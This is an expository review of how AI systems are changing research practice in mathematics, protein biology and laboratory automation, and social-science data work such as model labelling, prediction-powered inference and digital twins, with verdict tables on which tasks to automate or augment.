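On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that models can solve major problems in many fields, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

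The argument is that, in the past, the solution to a famous problem usually contained new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also chose problems to develop students' skills. A model can now supply the answer without anyone learning much, just as it can write an argument that its user has not thought through. The medallists add that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or to credit the earlier work behind them. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground", but they offer no measurements to support this prediction.

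More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in a reply that Proofs and Prompts published in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks many mathematicians may be needed to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this is not necessarily a flaw.

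Both sides expect people to do the interpreting but disagree about whether they will do enough of it. The classification took decades, and each part had an author who could explain it, whereas readers of a release of 722 manuscripts have no such person to ask. A mathematician who spends a year making sense of one of them also gets less glory than the first solver would have had. By planning to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results, OpenAI is trying to supply the missing incentive and in effect admitting that a published proof leaves a lot of work to do.

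Rushed formalisation could cause similar trouble. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of a large formal library but warn that doing it badly would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage. For example, Lean can accept two files that define the same object in incompatible ways, but the theorems in one are then hard to use in the other. Designing compatible definitions is slow and needs people who know how others will use them.

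### Authors and explanatory videos

Mathematicians and companies also disagree about who should get credit when a model finds a proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), signed by thousands of mathematicians and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Harris, who helped write the declaration, explains a wider worry behind it in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). He thinks company publicity, which journalists repeat uncritically, misrepresents what mathematics is for.

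AI systems are usually excluded from authorship because someone must answer for mistakes. That reason is weaker for a theorem that Lean has checked, since nobody has to vouch for the steps of the proof. But someone still has to vouch for the statement of the theorem, the citations and the claim that the result is new. A company can do part of this. OpenAI, for example, corrected its own record when it withdrew the three manuscripts. Listing Claude as the author accurately describes who found the proof, but it leaves readers with nobody to question.

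The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wants to know whether authors understand the papers they submit. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it argues that AI has made it much easier to write about important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.

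### Verdicts

Finding a proof is ready for automation when Lean code covers the main theorem, because a mathematician then has to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. Without such code, an expert still has to go through the argument, even if the same model wrote it. A model can also do a long calculation alone if there is an independent test of the answer, which should not come from the same model.

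| Part of the task | Verdict, December 2026 | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems that matter | By hand | Decide what would improve understanding |
| Finding a proof, with full Lean code | Automate | Read the formal statement |
| Finding a proof, without full Lean code | Augment | Check the whole argument |
| Translating a finished proof into Lean | Automate | Run the tests for axioms and a second kernel |
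| Writing definitions and formal statements | Augment | Compare them with what the paper claims |
| Long calculations with a known method | Automate | Arrange an independent check |
| Exposition and citations | Augment | Bring out the new ideas and credit earlier work |
| Understanding a result | By hand | Explain it and answer questions |
| Formalising papers that nobody would have formalised | Add | Decide which ones are worth it |
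| Searching other fields for uses of a method | Add | Ask specialists which uses are interesting |

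## Biology: protein models and laboratory experiments

To test a prediction that a drug will block a protein, a biologist has to make the protein, add the drug and measure what happens. Zitnik argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that such tests, unlike proof checks, are slow, expensive and only partly informative. A model can therefore automate a prediction in biology while people still do the experiment. Protein science is the best place to study this, because AlphaFold automated one well-defined task in July 2021 and public databases record what biologists did next.

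### Predicting a structure and designing a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. DNA sequencing reveals the order of the amino acids cheaply. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). In five decades, biologists solved about 130,000 different structures, less than 0.1% of known proteins.

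AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, mainly by comparing the sequence with related ones from other organisms. Suppose that position 12 of a protein usually carries a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, but that in the few species where position 12 is negative, position 80 is positive. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, since opposite charges attract. AlphaFold combines many such clues with patterns it learned from solved structures, and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

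In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein structures scored nearly 90 on average. The judges treat a score of 90 as equal in accuracy to an experiment. Until 2016, the winning teams had rarely scored above 40. Google DeepMind published 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

AlphaFold usually predicts one shape for a protein, but many proteins change shape when they bind a drug or another protein, and a drug designer may need the changed shape. ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes a way to correct for this by guiding the model with experimental data. Confident predictions can also be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

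AlphaFold is a predictive model. A generative design model instead starts with something a biologist wants a protein to do and proposes proteins that may never have existed. For example, to make a protein that sticks to a virus, researchers can use a model called RFdiffusion as follows:

1. They choose a patch on the surface of the virus.
2. RFdiffusion starts from random positions in space and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible protein backbone that fits the patch.
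3. Another model proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into that backbone.
4. AlphaFold predicts the shape of each sequence, and the researchers discard those that do not match the design.
5. The laboratory makes the remaining proteins and measures whether they bind.

In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) tested 95 of the model's protein designs for each of five targets. About 19% bound their target, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's earlier method. At the earlier rate, a batch of 95 designs would have only about a one-in-six chance of containing a binder, so a laboratory would have to test thousands. A few laboratories could do this, but for most, RFdiffusion made a new kind of project possible. These tests show only that a protein binds, not that it is a safe or effective drug.

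### Experiments after AlphaFold

The rate at which biologists deposited new protein structures did not fall after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, which suggests that its predictions could not replace experiments. Hill and Stein measured this rate in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before they can publish it. After removing duplicates and Covid-19 proteins, they had 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Laboratories also did not shift to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The average confidence score for the proteins they solved fell by one point, a small change given a standard deviation of more than ten.

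Some of this persistence may be habit. Hill and Stein acknowledge that experts may keep doing the work they trained for even when it has lost much of its value, but they note that leading journals still publish the results. Publication is weaker evidence of the work's value than it seems, because the referees are often structural biologists too.

The case that AlphaFold changed how people do these experiments is stronger. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's structure from the pattern of scattered waves. The pattern shows how strong the waves are but not how they line up, and the calculation needs both. Researchers usually estimate the missing information from the known structure of a similar protein, a shortcut called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, someone had to have already solved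 that similar structure.

Predicted structures removed much of that restriction. Among proteins with no detectable relative in the archive, just under half of the projects used molecular replacement before the release, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. Hill and Stein also compared proteins that had a usable relative, meaning one with at least 30% of the same sequence, with those that did not. The gap in the use of the shortcut shrank from about 40 points to less than ten. By the end of the period, more than half of the molecular-replacement projects without a usable relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of those with one. (These shares cover projects that reported their starting model.)

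The model produces a first draft of the structure, which researchers then correct by experiment, so structure determination is an augmented task. Predicting a protein's usual shape is automated. Nobody had to approve each of the 200 million structures, and users can check the confidence scores before deciding whether a prediction is good enough.

### Which proteins biologists chose

Studies disagree about whether AlphaFold drew experiments towards familiar proteins or away from them. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. They compared changes in experimental activity between proteins with higher and lower "coverage", the share of a protein's amino acids that AlphaFold predicts with a confidence of at least 70. Full coverage, compared with none, raised the rate of structure deposits by 41% overall and by 64% for proteins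 already in the archive. First structures of unsolved proteins did not become more common, and the proteins solved for the first time tended to be close relatives of ones already solved.

The 41% is the estimated increase for a protein with full coverage relative to one with none, not growth in the whole field. Average coverage is 87%, so most proteins differ by much less than the full range. In this kind of model, a 20-percentage-point difference in coverage implies an increase of 1.41^0.2 − 1, or about 7%. Relative gains of that size are compatible with the steady total that Hill and Stein found. The estimate also depends on adjusting for other changes, because in the raw data total deposits rose most for the proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this partly to better electron microscopes, which helped with large proteins that AlphaFold predicts less well.

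The new experiments often recorded what AlphaFold 2 cannot provide, such as a protein's other shapes or its structure when bound to a drug. They improve our understanding of well-known proteins. Mohnen and Gans worry about the proteins left out, because future models will be trained on today's experiments and have fewer examples from unexplored families.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of structural work devoted to novel proteins fell by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold, then stopped falling. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins with confident predictions. Structures from papers that used AlphaFold scored slightly worse on a standard measure of quality, but the difference disappeared once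 the researchers adjusted for the poorer raw data, which suggests that people were using it on harder cases.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams define a new protein. Sun and colleagues call a protein new if nobody has solved the structure of another member of its group, and the groups require sequences to be about 70% identical. Mohnen and Gans measure how far a protein lies from its nearest solved relative on a tree of sequences. A protein whose nearest solved relative is 50% identical would be new in the first study but fairly close to a solved protein in the second. Laboratories could be moving to proteins of this kind but not to the most isolated ones.

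The teams also use different comparisons. Sun and colleagues extrapolate an earlier trend, but a falling share has to level off eventually, even without AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with each other, so they would miss any effect AlphaFold had on all proteins equally. Neither difference fully explains why confident predictions are associated with more new proteins in one study but not in the other.

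Further evidence has not yet settled the direction of the shift. Hill and Stein cite work by Qian, who found that within narrow classes biologists moved away from the best-predicted proteins. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* reports that AlphaFold 2 users were more likely to submit structures unlike the known ones, but people who study unusual proteins also have more reason to use AlphaFold. None of the studies found a collapse in experimental work, which would have been visible in any of their datasets.

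### Research that a predicted shape made possible

Most biologists who use protein structures do not determine the structures themselves. Hill and Stein studied what these biologists did with 546,646 well-documented proteins, about 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Because AlphaFold's release revealed little about the proteins that already had structures, they can serve as a comparison group for the rest, about which it revealed a great deal.

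After the release, papers on unsolved proteins increased by an estimated 16% to 25% relative to papers on solved proteins, depending on how one counts a paper about several proteins. The estimates reach 35% to 40% by 2024. For example, if papers on solved proteins grew by 10% and papers on unsolved proteins by 32%, the relative increase would be 1.32/1.10 − 1, or 20%. The estimates exclude papers that report new structures. They fall to between 7% and 17% if a protein also counts as solved when someone has determined the structure of a fairly distant relative.

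Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the view that AlphaFold caused at least part of the increase. But some of the relative increase could come from biologists switching from solved proteins to unsolved ones, without any growth in research overall. The increase also started from a low base, since solved proteins had at least nine times as many papers per protein.

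In one of the new projects, Andrea Pauli's group studied fertilisation in zebrafish. They knew that sperm could not fertilise an egg without Bouncer, a protein on the egg's surface, but not how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the group to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that Bouncer recognises, and experiments supported the idea. Ryan Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that without the prediction, the group would have had to wait and hope for someone else's breakthrough. AlphaFold did the structural prediction alone, and the result gave people an experiment worth doing.

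In drug research, Hill and Stein found no significant rise so far in tests of whether small molecules bind to the previously unsolved proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and companies do not publish many of their tests. A plausible reason drug research has not increased is that a protein's shape does not show whether blocking it would help a patient. Biologists must first learn what the protein does in the disease, and they have only begun to do so for many of the proteins with newly predicted shapes.

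### What protocols leave out

People still have to run the experiments, which often fail. According to Mohnen and Gans, one American programme to solve protein structures on a large scale deposited structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose. Researchers had to copy the gene, get cells to produce the protein, purify it and obtain usable measurements, and any of these steps could fail.

Written protocols leave out some of the know-how an experiment requires. For example, a protocol might include the instruction "rinse the cells gently". An experienced biologist tilts the dish and lets the liquid run down the side, because a direct stream would wash the cells off the bottom. The person who wrote the protocol may have done this for so long that it no longer seemed worth mentioning. Other know-how, such as recognising cells that are about to die, is hard to put into words. Published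 protocols use the word "gently" thousands of times but rarely describe the movement, so even a language model trained on all of them would have little to learn it from. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King, who built the first robot scientists, lists "tacit experimental understanding" among the abilities in which people are still ahead.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's advice can make up for missing experience. In their randomised trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from language models and some without. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This would be expected if the know-how they lacked is not in the text that models learn from. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and models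 newer than the mid-2025 ones tested might do better. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already know how to handle cells and may only want to know why an experiment failed.

Biomni, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an agent for biomedical work at a computer. It chooses among specialised databases and software tools, writes analysis code and drafts experimental plans, such as the steps for inserting a gene into a bacterium. A person reviews the plan and carries it out. LabOS, which Cong and colleagues introduced in the same year, helps scientists at the bench. The scientist does the experiment by hand while wearing smart glasses, and a model compares the camera's view with the protocol so it can point out a wrong step in time for the scientist to correct it.

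LabOS might detect that a scientist is squirting liquid at the cells, which Biomni cannot do. Recordings from the glasses LabOS uses could also give later models examples of movements that nobody has written down. Most of the evidence for both systems comes from their developers' tests, which do not show how much an ordinary laboratory would gain.

### Laboratories that run overnight

Automated laboratories use robots to move samples between instruments, and some let a model choose the next experiment based on the results of the last. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company, builds them from wheeled carts with robotic arms, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Scientists can describe an experiment in plain language and have it run overnight on plates that hold 384 samples. Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said the "really wild moment" was seeing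 a lab notebook entry written by the model (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*).

In early 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo connected an AI agent to laboratory equipment and had it look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. Over several rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, it found recipes that cut the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark. The problem suited the system well because each experiment mixed small amounts of liquid and produced a numerical result, and a bad recipe cost very little. People had chosen the goal and built a laboratory that the agent could use to pursue it.

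Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has let an AI system propose the research questions as well. The group combined language models, automated reasoning and a robot to study brewer's yeast (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). The system picks a promising question, recommends an experiment, evaluates the outcome and revises its hypotheses. But King and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems to augment scientists for now, by taking over routine cycles of hypothesis and test. People still set priorities, decide what a finding means for the wider field and provide ethical oversight.

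People also deal with breakdowns. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make new materials about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the work. A graduate student then gets a message at night and tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. A more serious problem was interpreting the samples correctly, which turned out to be harder than making them. In 2023 the team reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the team had to correct the paper.

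Cost limits who can use such a laboratory. A Ginkgo system at a national laboratory in Washington State cost $47 million. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California studies microbes from the guts of cattle with a much smaller setup, which cost $1 million and is run by one automation engineer and one microbiologist. If equipment worth $1 million lasts five years, it costs $200,000 a year before salaries and supplies, or $2 per sample for a laboratory that processes 100,000 samples a year and $200 for one that processes 1,000. A group that needs to run an unusual experiment only twice is better off doing it by hand or paying a service such as Ginkgo's to run it remotely.

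### Mice, tissue and the case for optimism

Optimists expect robots to move beyond handling plates of liquid. According to an article in Semafor, humanoid robots with dexterous hands will handle mice and cut thin slices of tissue in the next few years. Laboratories could then work around the clock, and a scientist could plan a study with a chatbot and have robots carry it out at the press of a button. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, compares the company's automation to Waymo's self-driving cars of five years ago, which implies that most of the remaining problems will be solved with time.

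James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the experiments robots can do are still "fairly limited", mostly to certain kinds of chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be too expensive. In a survey Hall reports, 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments.

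King's reservations are more credible because King is an enthusiast who thinks progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule. King thinks machines can already do the separate parts of science, but that combining them remains an unsolved problem. A laboratory needs one system that can reason about causes, design the experiment, run the robot and record where each result came from. A faulty system could be worse than none, since King warns that such systems could "automate error" and link a machine's reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

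Zou and the optimists could both be right, because Zou describes what robots can do today and the optimists describe what they expect. The recent results favour Zou's account of the present, since none of them required a robot to handle a mouse. The OpenAI agent mixed liquids, King's system studied yeast, and Recursion, a drug company whose robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, works with cells on small plates. Better hands would let robots handle mice, but a tumour in a mouse would still take weeks to grow.

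### Verdicts

Biologists can rely on a predicted structure without an experiment when a rough shape is enough and the confidence scores are high. They need an experiment when the answer depends on exact atomic positions, a bound drug or a change of shape. Laboratory procedures are best suited to automation when they use liquids or cells, are repeated thousands of times and give results that a machine can measure. A model can help plan rare or delicate experiments and those on animals, but people still have to carry them out.

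| Part of the task | Verdict, December 2026 | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's usual shape | Automate | Read the confidence scores for the part they need |
| Determining a structure by experiment | Augment | Run the experiment and correct the predicted model |
| Studying proteins that had no structure | Add | Test what the predicted shape suggests |
| Designing proteins to order | Add | Choose the target and test the designs |
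| Planning an experiment | Augment | Revise the plan to fit the cells and equipment |
| Repeated tests on plates of liquid or cells | Automate | Maintain the robots and check odd results |
| Delicate or unfamiliar bench work | Augment | Do the handling, with a model watching for mistakes |
| Handling animals | By hand | Do the work and answer for the animals' welfare |
| Searching thousands of recipes in a closed loop | Add | Set the goal and confirm the best results |

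## Data produced by models: coded archives and simulated participants

In the social sciences, a language model can produce the data itself, whereas a robot that tests drugs on cells still measures something in the world. The model can label each speech in a political archive, or answer a survey in place of human respondents. Anyone can check a label by rereading the speech, but the only sure way to check a simulated answer is to ask the person whose answer it is meant to predict.

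### Labelling texts and images

A research assistant labels a text by reading it and applying a codebook, a set of written rules such as "answer yes if the speaker attacks an opponent". A model receives the same codebook with each text. At a minute per speech, 3,000 speeches take a person 50 hours, so a model that labels them replaces a research assistant. Five million speeches would take more than 40 years of full-time work, which no team would have attempted. Image archives have grown to a similar scale, and models can label millions of cells in minutes, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

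In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared models with people on labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies. They drew 100 texts from each study and had 13 models label them. All three, who were doctoral students, labelled the same texts separately and did not discuss hard cases. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, adjusts for chance agreement.

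| Tasks | Agreement between people | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven on which people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven on which people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, an old, small model that did worse. The other models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and both found the same tasks hard. Pairs of human coders agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a text was negative campaigning, but only 53% of the time on whether it used emotive rhetoric, which is little better than chance. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the first seven tasks, the models' agreement with one coder averaged about 0.89 when the other two coders agreed with each other and 0.66 when they did not.

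Vague rules probably explain much of this disagreement. For the task where agreement was about 0.27, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose to 0.64, and several models agreed with them at 0.54 to 0.64, although two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions. They also hired 165 crowd workers, the usual source of cheap labels, who agreed with the doctoral students less than the models did.

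The human benchmark in this study is fairly low. The coders had no training or practice rounds, and teams that practise usually agree more. GPT-5.5 also helped write the codebooks, which may have favoured instructions that models follow easily.

Inventing categories is a different task from applying them. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), experts rated the categories, or codes, that six open models and several people had created for the same sentences. The models scored higher on easy sentences, where people tended to read too much into the text, and people scored higher on complex ones. Newer models may have narrowed the gap on complex sentences.

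A company can also change or retire a model, after which nobody can reproduce its labels. In the debate *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), Schulz and others who favour using models report that this happened while they were revising a paper. They recommend open models, which a team can store and rerun. Using open models loses little accuracy, since those in the political science tasks did about as well as the commercial ones.

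### Correcting the labels with a small sample

A model that is right most of the time can still produce a false finding if it makes more errors on one group than another. Suppose two parties both attack their opponents in 30% of speeches, and a model catches 90% of the attacks. It also wrongly flags 10% of party A's harmless speeches and 25% of party B's, because party B's members are more sarcastic. The model will then report attacks in 34% of A's speeches and 44.5% of B's, even though the true rates are equal. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that treating a model's labels as observations can bias both regression estimates and the uncertainty around them.

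Researchers can correct for such errors if people label a small random sample of the same texts:

corrected mean = model's mean over all items + mean of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 10,000 speeches and finds an attack in 40% of them. People then label 500 of them, chosen at random, and find an attack in 36%, while the model's figure for the same 500 is 42%. The model overcounts by 6 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole archive is 40 − 6 = 34%. This is lower than the 36% people found because, judging by the model's labels, the share of speeches with an attack is slightly higher in the sample than in the whole archive.

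Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works even with a biased model, if the model's average error is the same in the sample as in the archive. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the bias cancels because both averages of the model's labels estimate the same quantity. If people had labelled the 500 most recent speeches instead, the correction might fail. The model might overcount attacks in recent speeches but miss old-fashioned insults in earlier ones, and subtracting 6 points would then move the estimate further from the truth.

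For the same reason, a team should not base the correction on the hardest texts. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review texts on which several models disagree, which is a good way to find gaps in a codebook. But models make more errors on those texts, so a correction based on them would be too large or too small. A team can sample some kinds of text more heavily if it knows each text's chance of selection and weights the results to match. If it has already used some labels to improve the model, it needs new ones for the correction. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) proposes splitting the human labels, using some to train the model and the rest for the correction.

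The margin of error depends on how often the model and people disagree about individual texts. Suppose they disagree on 50 of the 500 speeches, with 40 flagged only by the model and 10 only by people. The corrected estimate then has a 95% margin of about 2.7 points either way, compared with 4.1 for the hand labels alone. To get the same precision without a model, people would have to label about 1,100 speeches. But if the model and people disagreed on more than about 23% of the sample, and the overall difference were still 6 points, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the hand labels alone.

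*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that avoids this problem. The analyst multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula. A weight of 1 gives the correction above, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from hand labels alone. For planning, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* gives the rule of thumb that the number of hand labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the model's labels account for. In the example, R² is about 0.64, so the team needs roughly 64% fewer hand labels.

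All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, which Nakamura and colleagues dispute for ambiguous texts. They suggest reporting a range instead. If 30% of speeches clearly contain an attack, 62% clearly do not, and a careful reader could defend either answer for the other 8%, then the share with an attack is between 30% and 38%. More hand labels would not narrow that range, but a clearer definition of "attack" might. Researchers can use the correction when trained people agree on how to apply a concept, and report a range otherwise.

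### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers simulate a survey by giving a model a short profile, such as "a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican", and asking how that person would answer. Repeating this for thousands of profiles is called silicon sampling. To simulate an experiment, they give the model different messages with different profiles and compare the average answers.

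Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that the predictions also held up for unpublished experiments, which makes it less likely that the model did well only because it had read the results.

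*Nature* published the final version in 2026. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4 ranked the effects well but predicted them to be about twice their actual size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects even though each is twice as large. A researcher who trusted those sizes would recruit too few participants, because halving an effect quadruples the number needed to detect it. A study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect would have about a 29% chance of detecting the real one.

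Newer models are better at predicting the size of effects, at least when researchers ask for a forecast directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before their trials. The results came out only after the models' training data ended. For 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. So if a training programme raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, a typical forecast would be between about 0.05 and 0.15. The average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was about half that of always predicting no effect.

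The forecasts were also close to the right scale. For three recent models, lines fitted to the forecasts and actual results had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would be ideal, so GPT-4's exaggeration may come from its age or from the method of simulating people one by one. Vivalt dropped about half of the candidate effects because the registered plan and the published result did not match closely enough, and the rest may be easier to forecast than average. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* also cites blind spots in models' forecasts of field experiments that involve gender, ethnicity or social norms.

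Vivalt asks what researchers gain from running trials when a model can forecast the results this well. One answer is that they need new trials to check whether the forecasts are still accurate.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that simulates one real person, using that person's earlier answers or an interview. The best-known early twins came from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. They scored 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. This score is the rate at which twins match people's answers, divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. For example, if people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a twin that matches them 68% of the time scores 0.68 / 0.80, or 85%.

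Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. They used a public set of twins instead, based on about 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Those twins had scored 88% in an earlier test but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. For a harder test, they invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article, and put the same questions to their twins.

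They divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1 to get accuracy. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
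| Nothing (model's default answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 points higher than the 63% from random answers. The 500 answers added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with age, party, income and similar facts. They improved the correlation more. It measures how well the twins predict which people will score higher than others, and at 0.20 it is still weak.

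The interview study reported a much higher correlation because it compared answers across questions for each person. Nearly everyone agrees that family is important and disagrees that stealing is fine, so a model that gave every person the same two answers would score well on that measure without distinguishing between people. Social scientists usually want to know which people hold a view, which requires calculating the correlation across people for each question.

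The twins' mean answer also differed from the human mean, by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes it about as informative as a survey of ten people. Their answers varied less than people's on 94% of outcomes, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The twins answered factual questions almost perfectly, where people made mistakes. They tended strongly to stick with a default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same thing, presumably because the classic result was in the training data.

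Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, which is now old, but when they tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, none did clearly better. Training a model on human data may help more than switching to a newer one. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments and improved its match with people's answers in unseen studies by 36%. But Centaur, another model trained on human behaviour, did worse than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues built twins on it.

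Tests in 2026 have produced similar results. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center experiment in which digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests personas built from a long-running Dutch panel. Adding personal histories brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one, especially for stable traits and values. But the personas still predicted individuals poorly, and they did not reproduce the relationships between a person's answers, which a researcher would need to study,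 for example, whether lonely people are less trusting.

Survey companies have found the same weakness on new topics, though they have an interest in finding it. Morris, Leff and Enns work with Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, they report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 cut its average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In an ordinary survey, a larger sample reduces the error caused by chance in who was picked, but simulated people share one model, so adding more of them doesn't reduce its bias.

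Getting similar results from repeated simulations doesn't show that they match people. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study of attitudes to meat substitutes with 21 synthetic datasets and three human samples, in which the synthetic datasets matched each other better than they matched the human samples. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models against a large American election survey and found that the results were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt. This gives researchers another choice they can vary until they get a convenient result.

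### Replacing participants

In the 2025 debate, Bender, Bergstrom and West argue that models cannot stand in for survey participants or for people who label data, because models produce sequences of words without meaning or intent. To study people's opinions, they write, "we need to work with actual people". This argument is unconvincing for labelling, since a label is useful if it agrees with what careful readers would say, whatever produced it. The argument is stronger for surveys, because they collect people's own opinions and a model has none.

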